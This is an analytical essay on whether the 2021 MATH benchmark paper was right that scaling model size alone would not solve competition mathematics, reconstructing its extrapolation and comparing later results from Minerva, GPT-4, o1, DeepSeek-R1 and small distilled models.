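# The 2021 MATH paper's claim that scaling alone would not solve competition mathematics

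## The MATH benchmark and the extrapolation behind the claim

MATH is a collection of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions, used to test how well language models (programs that learn to predict text) solve mathematics. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in March 2021 in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. The best model they tried scored 6.9%. They argued that building bigger models would be an impractical way to raise that score very far, and that the field would probably need new algorithms. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% sixteen months later, and by the end of 2024 the best models were above 90%. Whether those scores count against the 2021 argument depends on its exact claim, which was narrower than people often remember, and on its evidence, which was thin.

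### What the test contains

The problems come from contests such as the AMC 10 and AMC 12 (American Mathematics Competitions) and the harder AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination). They cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus. Each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5 within its subject. The opening questions of an AMC 8 paper are often level 1, and AIME problems are level 5. All 12,500 problems have worked solutions, and they are split into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing.

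In one of the easier examples, Tom has one red marble, one green, one blue and three identical yellow ones. The task is to count the distinct pairs he could pick. He can take two yellows, which is one pair, or two different colours out of the four, which makes six more, so the answer is 7.

A program grades each solution by comparing the model's final answer with the reference answer, allowing for harmless differences of notation such as 0.5 against 1/2. It ignores the derivation, so a long solution with one slip at the end earns nothing, while a flawed one that reaches the right answer earns full credit. Hendrycks and colleagues print a solution in which the model mishandles an inequality and still arrives at the correct answer, 8.

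"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" includes a human comparison in which six university students had an hour to solve 20 random test problems without a calculator. A student who dislikes mathematics got 8 right (40%). A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 (90%) and missed the other two through arithmetic slips. The remaining four scored 13, 14, 15 and 18. Four of the six had co-written the paper and the other two were friends or acquaintances of theirs, so the scores give only a rough sense of scale, a limitation noted in the paper. The comparison does explain why 40% is the target in the extrapolation that follows. According to the paper, even that score would be impressive for a machine.

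### What Hendrycks and colleagues claimed

The MATH paper tested two families of OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The GPT-2 models came in four sizes, from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size). They were trained on a large set of practice problems and then fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrower set of data, here the MATH training problems. GPT-3, with up to 175 billion parameters, received neither kind of training. It was tested with few-shot prompting, in which its input contained eight example problems with answers but no working, followed by the problem to solve.

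The GPT-2 models scored 5.4% at 0.1 billion parameters, 6.2% at 0.3 billion, 6.4% at 0.7 billion and 6.9% at 1.5 billion. The largest GPT-3 had more than a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2 but scored lower, at 5.2%. In these results, how a model was trained already mattered more than its size.

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded from this that "simply increasing budgets and model parameter counts will be impractical" for strong mathematical reasoning "if scaling trends continue", and that "we will likely need new algorithmic advancements". They made this claim in both the March preprint and the later NeurIPS conference version. They hedged it a little unevenly, dropping "likely" in the introduction and writing in the conclusion that the field needs "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs".

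The claim is conditional on the scaling trend continuing, so a break in the trend would make it inapplicable rather than false, and the argument would move to what caused the break. It concerns money and parameter counts, and includes no estimate of what better training data might do. It is also specific to mathematics. The group thought MATH was the exception, and predicted in the same paper that larger models would soon solve LogiQA, a test of logical puzzles, by size alone if trends continued.

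### Rebuilding the figure of 10³⁵

The claim's main support was an estimate that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% accuracy, "assuming a log-linear scaling trend". Under such a trend, each tenfold increase in model size adds the same number of percentage points. Hendrycks and colleagues did not show the calculation, but the following reconstruction gives their figure.

From the smallest to the largest GPT-2 model, parameter count grew 15-fold and accuracy rose by 1.5 points, to 6.9%. A 15-fold increase is about 1.18 orders of magnitude, so accuracy rose about 1.28 points per tenfold increase in size. At that rate, gaining the 33.1 points needed to reach 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases. Starting from 1.5 billion parameters, that is roughly 10³⁵ parameters.

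The arithmetic is correct, but the result is sensitive to small changes in approach. The table below repeats the calculation with other reasonable choices from the same paper.

| Scores behind the line | Points per tenfold | Parameters for 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, smallest and largest | 1.28 | 10³⁵ |
| GPT-2, best fit to all four | 1.22 | 10³⁶ |
| GPT-3, 2.7 and 175 billion (March preprint) | 1.27 | 10³⁹ |
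| GPT-3, 13 and 175 billion (NeurIPS version) | 1.95 | 10²⁹ |
| GPT-2 endpoints, sampling error at its most favourable | 2.08 | 10²⁵ |
| GPT-2 endpoints, sampling error at its least favourable | 0.48 | 10⁷⁹ |

The last two rows need explaining. With 5,000 test problems, the standard errors are about 0.32 points for a score of 5.4% and 0.36 points for a score of 6.9%. If these errors are independent, the 1.5-point gain between the scores is uncertain by about ±0.94 points at the 95% level. They are probably not quite independent, since both models were tested on the same problems, and that would narrow the range somewhat. Repeating the division with the two extremes of the ±0.94-point range gives answers of 10²⁵ and 10⁷⁹. This leaves out random variation between training runs, which would widen the range.

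The scores by subject look noisy too. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did slightly worse in number theory and intermediate algebra than the model one-fifteenth its size. It also did better on precalculus (8.8%) than on prealgebra (8.3%), though people find precalculus harder. Some of the correct answers behind its 6.9% overall score may well have been lucky guesses at small whole numbers.

No one could build a model of any size in the table, even one with 10²⁵ parameters, so if the trend were a straight line, scaling alone would be impractical despite the uncertainty. The argument's weak point is assuming a straight line.

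### Why a score near zero is a poor guide

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 75% of the time solves about 6% of such problems, which is roughly GPT-2's score on MATH. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. The first 15-point gain in step accuracy raises the score by 29 points, and the next nine-point gain raises it by 55. Early on, the final score alone would show almost no progress. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to long tasks: with constant and independent step accuracy, the length of task a model can finish grows very fast once that accuracy passes about 80%.

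Researchers have argued since 2022 about how much of the apparent suddenness of language models' improvement comes from this effect. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples where scores stayed at chance over a wide range of sizes and then climbed. The paper acknowledged that exact-match scoring could hide steady gains on multi-step problems, but called this "at best an incomplete explanation" because similar jumps appear on classification tasks, which don't require a series of correct steps.

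One of their examples closely resembles the MATH case. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, when given one solved example. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture was the cause and suggested a different one. PaLM, a later Google model with 540 billion parameters, beat chance without that change.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that apparent sudden jumps in ability can come from how answers are scored. If a model gets each token (a word fragment or digit) right with probability *p*, and the answer has *n* tokens, then accuracy is about *p*ⁿ, so a smooth rise in *p* produces a sharp rise in accuracy. In tests of GPT-3's arithmetic, scoring the same outputs by the number of wrong digits, instead of marking whole answers right or wrong, turned the sudden jump into a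 smooth slope. With more test questions, small models that had seemed incapable turned out to be slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a suite of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

Exact-match scoring explains much of the 10³⁵ figure, but on the GPT-2 data it does not explain the conclusion that scaling alone would not be enough. In the illustrative model, the loss per token falls as a power of model size, so the negative logarithm of accuracy does too, whatever the answer's length. For GPT-2 on MATH, that quantity fell from 2.92 to 2.67 over the 15-fold increase in size, or about 7% per tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 40% accuracy, where the quantity is 0.92, would take about 14 more tenfold increases, or a model of roughly 3 × 10²³ parameters. That is some twelve orders of magnitude below the published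 figure, but still about two trillion times the size of GPT-3. For 40% to become feasible, the underlying skill had to start improving faster with scale than it had across the four GPT-2 models.

Three papers also challenge the metric explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that two knowledge tests still show a tipping point under continuous metrics once a model's training loss (its error at predicting text) falls below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that small models trained on addition cluster into distinct groups depending on the random seed, also under a continuous metric. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the numerical score for emergence that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used, because their threshold would not count results of 5%, 10%,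 20% and 90% from four models as a jump. The metric explanation seems right about exact-match arithmetic, the case most like MATH, but overstated as a general account.

### What later work found about predicting scores

Whatever causes the jumps, the 2021 claim depends on extrapolating a benchmark score, and current evidence shows that such scores can't be extrapolated very far. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores were noisy, stayed flat, reversed direction or rose suddenly, and small changes in set-up could move a task from one group to another. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews the work since then and similarly concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity without removing it.

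Part of the difficulty of predicting benchmark accuracy from scale is specific to multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced it to the wrong options, because accuracy depends on how much probability a model gives to each of them as well as to the right one. MATH has no answer options, so that mechanism does not apply to it.

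Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, using MATH itself and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They took the Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and sampled at least 16,000 attempts per problem on 128 problems from each test. They then tried to predict the performance of the model trained with the most compute (the total arithmetic spent on training) from models trained with less. On GSM8K, forecasts from compute were reliable only when the largest model in the fit was within about two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of the target. On MATH, one key parameter of the fit stayed stable over three orders of magnitude. They also cite OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's score on a coding test, which worked over about three. The 2021 estimate extrapolated across 26 orders of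 magnitude from data that spanned 1.2.

Extrapolation is even less reliable when scores start near zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in which a standard S-shaped curve was fitted to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on recent AIME problems. The curve predicted close to 100% for a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 12%. On GSM8K, the same kind of fit was 13 points too low for a model that scored 25.9%. Near-zero scores can therefore make forecasts too high or too low, because they barely constrain the curve.

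To fix this, they give each model part of a worked solution, so that even weak models score above zero, and fit one curve to model size and amount of help together. Across the model families and tests they report, this cut the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. Another recent method, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), trains a network to predict the curves directly. Its average error on 66 tasks is about 2 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. Forecasts have improved, but these methods are designed to predict the next models from the same recipe, not the effects of changing it.

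Hendrycks and colleagues had run their own hint experiment in 2021. They showed a 0.7-billion-parameter GPT-2 the whole worked solution except the final answer, and it got about 40% right. They read this as room for improvement. It also suggested how far the model was from carrying a solution through, which could not be seen from its 6.4% score alone.

### Practice data and written-out steps

Two other results in the 2021 paper pointed to ways of raising the score without increasing model size. The first came from adding practice material. The paper introduced a training set called AMPS, with over 100,000 exercises from Khan Academy, a free teaching site, and about 5 million more generated with Mathematica software. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored 5.5% without AMPS and 6.9% with it, about the same gain as from a 15-fold increase in parameters. In the NeurIPS version, the 0.1-billion-parameter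 model with AMPS scored 5.4%, roughly matching a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 without it, whose score is given as 5.6% in the results table and 5.2% in the text.

Adding more mathematical text did not always help. A 0.3-billion-parameter model scored 6.2% with AMPS alone and 6.0% when 3 gigabytes of questions and answers from a mathematics forum were added. Still, AMPS, a dataset that a university group could assemble, gave a gain equal to that from a ten- to hundredfold increase in model size. This casts some doubt on an extrapolation that varied only parameters. How well the claim holds up depends partly on whether such data counts as "scaling" or "method".

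The other result, which looked discouraging at the time, was that accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when Hendrycks and colleagues had the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 write out its steps before answering. They suspected that an early mistake derailed everything after it. Training on worked solutions did raise the model's accuracy, from 6.3% to 6.9%, but only when it then gave its answer directly.

They did not treat this as a permanent limit. They expected that once generation became more reliable, their worked solutions could teach models to use the extra space and score higher. They could not tell from GPT-2 how large a model that would take. Wei and colleagues later reported that prompting a model to write out its reasoning (chain of thought) beat direct answers on mathematical word problems only from around 100 billion parameters, some 70 times the size of the model in the 2021 test. The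 threshold depends on the task and the training. With fine-tuning, writing out the steps helped on eight-digit addition from 40 million parameters. GPT-3 already had more than 100 billion parameters in 2021, but in the MATH experiments it had at most 20 tokens for its final answer and no room to show any work.

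## What raised the scores: comparisons that separate size from method

In 2022 a Google team trained its Minerva models on a large amount of mathematical text and allowed them up to 512 tokens per solution. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports scores for three model sizes, with and without the extra mathematical training and with and without repeated attempts. These comparisons come close to a controlled experiment on how much of the rise in scores came from size.

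### How Google built Minerva

Minerva has no new architecture. The team took three of Google's general-purpose PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and continued training them to predict text, using 38.5 billion tokens of mathematics. Of these, 17.5 billion came from web pages and 21 billion from papers on the arXiv preprint server. Scripts that clean web text often remove formulas along with the page's code, but Google's script kept formulas such as E = mc² intact. Lewkowycz and colleagues describe this dataset as the main novelty of their work.

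Minerva was not trained on MATH's 7,500 training problems. Each prompt contained four of those problems with worked solutions, and the model then wrote its own solution, ending in a final answer. An algebra program checked whether differently written answers, such as 1/√3 and √3/3, were equivalent. This raised the score by about a point compared with exact string matching.

The headline scores came from majority voting, in which the model writes many solutions to the same problem and the most common final answer counts as its answer.

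### Size, data and voting

| | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| With mathematical data (Minerva) | 14.1% | 27.6% | 33.6% |
| With mathematical data and voting | 25.4% | 43.4% | 50.3% |

The PaLM row is close to a direct test of the 2021 claim, because the recipe stays the same and the size changes. A 63-fold increase in parameters bought 7.3 points. The largest PaLM has three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and 360 times as many as the largest GPT-2, yet it beat that GPT-2's 6.9% by less than two points. (GPT-2 did have the advantage of fine-tuning on MATH.)

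PaLM's score rose by about 4 points per tenfold increase in size, roughly three times the GPT-2 rate. Extending that trend in a straight line, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with theirs, puts 40% at about 3 × 10¹⁹ parameters. This is some sixteen orders of magnitude below their estimate of 10³⁵, but still about 50 million times the size of the largest PaLM. Other curves give lower estimates. If accuracy grows as a power of model size, 40% needs about 2 × 10¹³ parameters, or 35 times the largest PaLM. If the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of size, the assumption that gave 3 × 10²³ for GPT-2, it needs around 10¹⁵. Three data points are too few to show which curve is right. The trend did get steeper after 2021, but even the lowest estimate requires some 20 trillion parameters, so size alone was still an impractical route to 40%.

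Training on mathematical data raised scores far more. Minerva 8B, the smallest Minerva model, scored 14.1%, well ahead of a plain PaLM model 63 times its size. If PaLM's straight-line trend continued, a model without that data would need about 10¹³ parameters to match that score, roughly a thousand times as many as Minerva 8B. With voting, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva model reached 43.4%, past the 40% mark. It has about a third as many parameters as GPT-3, which already existed when Hendrycks and colleagues made their estimate.

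Size still mattered. Going from 8 to 540 billion parameters added 7.3 points to plain PaLM's score, 19.5 points once the models had been trained on the mathematical data, and 24.9 points with voting as well. How much of the climb from 1.5% to 50.3% came from size therefore depends on the order in which the changes are counted. Size accounts for about 7 of the 49 points if it is counted first and 25 if it is counted last.

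The 540-billion-parameter model's scores probably understate the effect of size. That model saw only 26 billion tokens in the mathematical training stage, less than one pass through the data, while the 8B model saw 164 billion and the 62B model 109 billion. Lewkowycz and colleagues call it "highly undertrained" compared with the other two. The modest gain from 27.6% for the 62B model to 33.6% for the 540B model may be due more to this undertraining than to diminishing returns from size.

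Another comparison used problems on which the 8B and 62B models each gave one answer clearly more often than any other, and only one model's answer was right. The larger model was right on 201 of these problems and the smaller on 15. In the 201 cases, the 8B model's most common errors were incorrect reasoning (82) and incorrect calculation (70), while it relied on a wrong fact in only 16. The larger model seems to have made fewer errors per step.

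Training on MATH problems raised scores much less than training on the broad mathematical text. Fine-tuning on MATH raised PaLM 8B from 1.5% to 5.6%, nearly the same score as the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 without its extra practice set. Fine-tuning slightly lowered Minerva 8B's score, from 14.1% to 13.4% at best.

### Chain of thought and majority voting

All nine scores in the table come from models that write out their steps, so the table can't show what chain of thought contributed. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains worked solutions instead of bare answers, and the model imitates the format. It uses the steps it has already written to predict the next one, so a long calculation becomes a series of short ones.

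The value of writing out steps depends on model size, though, and the MATH scores loosely fit the threshold of about 100 billion parameters that Wei and colleagues reported. In 2021 a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 answering directly scored 3.0%, twice what PaLM 8B later scored with its steps written out. The largest PaLM, however, scored 8.8%, against 5.2% for the largest GPT-3. The models and prompts differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, some of the steeper PaLM trend reflects a method that small models could not yet use, and the "size alone" row does not fully isolate the effect of size.

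Majority voting, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022 under the name self-consistency, works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 30% of attempts and gives no single wrong answer in more than 10%. One attempt will usually fail, but in 64 attempts the right answer should appear about 19 times and any given wrong answer at most about 6, so the vote is almost always right. If the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, voting will usually select that wrong answer.

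Voting added between 11 and 17 points on MATH, with larger gains for larger models. It also works without special data, raising the largest plain PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The gain comes from the vote itself rather than from having more solutions to choose from. Under the same strict string matching, Minerva 62B scored 42.0% with voting and 23.8% when Lewkowycz and colleagues instead picked the solution to which the model assigned the highest probability.

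Voting is hard to classify as either method or scale. It requires no further training, but generating 64 attempts takes far more compute than generating one, and "budgets" was one of the two things Hendrycks and colleagues thought would not be enough. The gains do level off, and on MATH, 64 attempts give 97% of the accuracy available from very large numbers of attempts.

Minerva 62B also solved many problems that voting got wrong. In 256 attempts at each problem, it produced the right final answer at least once on 84.5% of problems. Some of those answers were flukes, and after discounting them, Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the model had found a sound solution to more than 68% of problems. Voting selected the right answer on 43.4%, so a better way of choosing among the model's solutions could have added about 25 points with no change in size.

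### Memorisation and wrong reasoning

Minerva's high scores could have come from memorizing test problems in its training data. To check, Lewkowycz and colleagues took the 100 correctly answered problems on which the 62B model's vote was most decisive and searched the mathematical web pages it was trained on for overlapping text. They read the 250 closest matches and found none of the 100 problems. They then reworded 20 correctly answered problems or changed the numbers, and found no clear drop in accuracy. Finally, they discarded solutions that closely resembled the official ones, and the voting score did not fall much.

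These checks are decent but small. Twenty altered problems are too few to detect a modest effect from memorisation, and the team acknowledges that some MATH problems are on the web. But memorisation would have to be very widespread to explain a jump from 8.8% to 33.6%.

The Minerva researchers read the 62B model's solutions to 100 random problems, 20 from each difficulty level. About 8% of its correct answers rested on faulty or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% at level 5. Excluding 8% of the correct answers lowers the model's single-attempt score from 27.6% to about 25%. The level 5 figure is more worrying, but it is based on only the few level 5 problems, out of 20, that the model got right.

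### Same size, different decade

Another way to separate size from method is to keep the size fixed and let everything else change. In 2021 the best score from a 1.5-billion-parameter model was 6.9%. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes a large model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It also describes several small models trained on the large model's output, a procedure called distillation.

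The smallest of these models has 1.5 billion parameters. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists it at 83.9% on MATH-500, a subset of 500 test problems that many later papers use. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) gives 81.8%, apparently on the same subset, judging by the fractions. By either figure, the score rose by at least 75 points with no increase in parameters.

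The survey also lists several models that add reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best of which scores 87.8%. The last few points of that score are somewhat doubtful, because *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-tested models of this kind and found little or no statistically significant gain over the distilled model. It also found that random seeds and sampling settings could move scores by several points, especially on small tests. These effects are far too small to explain a 75-point rise.

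At least one of the newer small models seems to have scored well without far more computing behind it. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.04 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 237 billion mostly mathematical tokens. It scored 60.7% on MATH-500 straight after initial training. An average of three short further runs reached 81.5% when it reasoned at length before answering. After the rest of its training, the model scores 94% on the 2026 AIME.

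Limite's training took an estimated 1.7 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The research group Epoch AI puts GPT-2's at about 4 × 10²¹, a figure that appears in *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024). Limite had fewer parameters than the largest GPT-2 and, if both estimates are roughly right, used less training compute, yet it solves problems that GPT-2 could hardly begin.

Results from Limite, a billion-parameter model, also suggest that training can change how large a model must be to benefit from written-out reasoning. At first, asking the model to reason freely before its solution lowered its score slightly, from 61.8% to 59.2%, much as writing out steps had hurt GPT-2. Prignano and colleagues then trained it further on a 6-billion-token mixture rich in worked reasoning. In each of three runs after that training, reasoning first raised the score by 5.6 to 8.4 points. It is less clear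 whether reasoning hurt the model before the extra training, because it already gained from reasoning in a test that drew answers at random.

The small models depended on large ones to get this far. DeepSeek's learned directly from a much bigger model. Limite's learned mainly from a 3-billion-parameter model, which supplied 5.5 million solutions, but some of its later training data came from models with 27 and 32 billion parameters, and much of its original training text was also synthetic. Limite's compute estimate is barely more than its model's initial training would need, so it can hardly include the compute used by those other models. Finding good reasoning may require much more scale than copying it. If so, the fixed-size comparison is good evidence of what a small model can learn, but weaker evidence of what the field could have achieved with small models alone.

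When the method is held fixed, accuracy again rises with model size, and by more than it did in 2021. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* tests five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, all fine-tuned on s1K, a small set of long worked solutions. Accuracy on MATH was 42.6% at 1.5 billion parameters, 57.9% at 3 billion, 74.0% at 7 billion, 79.4% at 14 billion and 87.0% at 32 billion. The next table compares this rate of improvement with the earlier ones.

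| Recipe | Parameters (billions) | Points per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned (2021) | 0.1 to 1.5 | 1.3 |
| PaLM | 8 to 540 | 4 |
| Minerva, one attempt | 8 to 540 | 11 |
| Minerva, voting | 8 to 540 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned on s1K | 1.5 to 32 | 33 |

Some of the increase comes from exact-match scoring, which makes scores rise slowly with model size when they are near zero. Even so, how much size helps clearly depends on the method, and Hendrycks and colleagues based their estimate on only one.

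More teaching data can also compensate for smaller size. DeepSeek's distilled models, which were trained on far more teacher output than s1K contains, score from 81.8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 91.4% at 32 billion. That gap is about 10 points, compared with 44 for the s1K models. The smallest distilled model scores higher than the 14-billion-parameter s1K model, though it had an advantage because DeepSeek built it on a version of Qwen2.5 that already specialised in mathematics.

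### Refuted or borne out?

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, treats the 2021 claim as one of many failed predictions about the limits of deep learning. He quotes it, paraphrases it as "we would need fundamental new breakthroughs to solve MATH, or so they thought", and points out that scores rose from about 5% to 50% by mid-2022 and later passed 90%. He concludes that one should never bet against deep learning.

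This is a fair comment on the mood of the time. He quotes a member of the MATH team recalling that a colleague had called the dataset pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. The comment is weaker as an argument against the claim itself, because he gives methods much of the credit in the same essay. He describes chain of thought as a "small algorithmic tweak" that can be worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics. He also estimates that the cost of running a model that scores about 50% on MATH fell nearly a thousandfold in under two years, and offers this as a sign of algorithmic progress. On that account, Hendrycks and colleagues were right that bigger budgets and parameter counts would not be enough by themselves, but wrong to expect that the missing piece would have to be a breakthrough.

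The contrary reading is that the claim proved correct, since scores rose sharply only when researchers changed the method. PaLM's 8.8% is the best evidence for this reading, and the fixed-size comparison also supports it. The evidence is weaker for the other half of the claim, that new algorithms were needed. Minerva kept PaLM's architecture and training objective, and its biggest gain came from a better collection of text, which is hard to call an algorithmic advance. Chain of thought and voting are new methods, but they are simple ones, and both helped larger models more. Lewkowycz and colleagues themselves credit "the combination of training data, scale and inference techniques", which does not strongly support either reading.

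Much of the disagreement is about what "scaling" includes. These comparisons support the claim if scaling means adding parameters, as it did in the 2021 calculation. But Minerva reached 50% largely by scaling if the term covers anything a laboratory can buy more of, including mathematical text and 64 attempts at every question.

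## Published scores from GPT-4 to the reasoning models

Scores on MATH kept rising after Minerva's 50.3% but became harder to compare. Some scores cover the full test and others cover 500 of its problems. Some systems had one attempt per problem, others had more than a thousand, and one could run code.

### GPT-4 and a grader for each step

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The benchmark table in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists a score of 92.0% on GSM8K, the grade-school test, but no score on MATH. The report also gives results for two of the contests that MATH draws on. GPT-4 got 5 of 25 questions right on the 2022 AMC 10, the number expected from guessing among five options, and 10 of 25 on the AMC 12.

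OpenAI also included problems from the MATH and GSM8K training sets in GPT-4's training data. This is a legitimate use of those problems, but Minerva was not trained this way. OpenAI advises treating GPT-4's GSM8K score as between a few-shot result and the result of tuning for the benchmark, and the same caution applies to MATH scores from models built on GPT-4.

In May 2023 an OpenAI team published such scores in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The team took the base GPT-4 model, trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text and had it write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem. Majority voting over these solutions scored 69.6%. Minerva's results had suggested that voting gets many problems wrong even when the model has written a sound solution, and the team trained a second model to find those solutions.

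To train this grader, people marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. They produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, most of which were convincing but had a wrong final answer. The grader learned to estimate the probability that each step is correct, and it scores a whole solution by multiplying those probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, but if one drops to 0.3, the product falls to 0.25. The system submits the solution with the highest score, so it can choose a right answer that appears only a few times among hundreds of wrong ones.

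Selecting solutions this way scored 78.2%. A grader trained only on whether the final answer was right did slightly better than voting. Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which the graders differed only in the feedback they learned from, and step-by-step feedback again produced the better grader.

The 78.2% was measured on 500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems, chosen at random and now known as MATH-500. The team moved the other 4,500 into its training data to give the grader more problems to learn from. The grader had not trained on the 500, but it had far more MATH problems to learn from than the benchmark's original split allows. With only 500 test problems, the score also has a margin of error of about ±3.6 points.

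In August 2023, *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* reported 84.3% on MATH. This version of GPT-4 could write and run Python. It was prompted to check its answer with more code and correct its reasoning if the check failed. The final answer came from a weighted vote in which answers that passed the check counted more. Running code changes what the test measures, since a short program can solve many competition problems by trying every possibility.

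### o1 and the recipe DeepSeek published

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 94.8% on MATH with one attempt per problem, compared with 85.5% for a preview version and 60.3% for GPT-4o, its standard model at the time. The test was most likely MATH-500, a subset of MATH. *DeepSeek-R1*, which takes its o1 results from official reports, later listed the December 2024 version of o1 at 96.4% on MATH-500.

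The gap between o1 and GPT-4o may be smaller than OpenAI reported. DeepSeek measured 74.6% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on MATH-500, 14 points above OpenAI's number. Differences in version, prompt or grading could explain this, and any of them would be a reason to give little weight to small gaps between scores from different laboratories.

OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing well on a task and so makes it more likely to repeat what worked. The model writes a long chain of thought before answering. According to OpenAI, training taught it to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the current one fails. Its accuracy on the AIME rose smoothly with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used for answering. On the 2024 AIME, it solved 74% of problems with one attempt each, 83%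 with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000.

The announcement does not explain how OpenAI rewarded the model. DeepSeek published its own recipe four months later. It started from a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The purest version, R1-Zero, then learned by reinforcement learning alone, without studying any human-written solutions at that stage:

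1. The model writes 16 solutions to a question.
2. A program rewards each solution whose final answer is correct. There is a further reward for the right format, but none for the quality of the reasoning.
3. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes solutions with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

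If all 16 answers have the right format and 4 are correct, each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

R1-Zero was not rewarded for long reasoning, yet its solutions grew to thousands of tokens during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Its one-attempt score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its accuracy on level 5 MATH problems rose from about 55% to about 90%.

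R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek added training on readable examples and further rounds of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500.

| Date | System | Test set | Attempts per problem | Tools | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | GPT-4 base, majority vote | MATH-500 | up to 1,860 | none | 69.6% |
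| May 2023 | GPT-4 base, step grader | MATH-500 | up to 1,860 | none | 78.2% |
| August 2023 | GPT-4 Code Interpreter | MATH | several, weighted vote | Python | 84.3% |
| September 2024 | o1 | probably MATH-500 | 1 | none mentioned | 94.8% |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | MATH-500 | 1 (average of 16) | none | 90.2% |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 1 (average of 16) | none | 97.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 is the company's ordinary chat model, built on the same base as R1. It had already scored above 90% on MATH-500, which left little room to measure the effect of R1's extra reasoning training. The difference is much clearer on the 2024 AIME, where V3 scored 39.2% and R1 scored 79.8%.

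### A new algorithm or a new kind of scaling?

Hendrycks and colleagues had expected the field to need new algorithms, and reinforcement learning for reasoning looks like the best candidate so far. But the algorithm is not very new. GRPO, from 2024, simplifies PPO, from 2017, which belongs to a family of methods that goes back to at least 1992. The new part was applying reinforcement learning at scale to a strong language model, with an automatic check on the answers.

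*o1 a technical primer* describes o1 as a new kind of scaling, in which a developer gets better decisions by using more compute at the time of answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* emphasises o1's method, which applies chain of thought in training as well as in answering but still depends on a fixed body of pretraining data. Both descriptions seem right. More compute at the time of answering helped, but it could not have helped much before the method changed.

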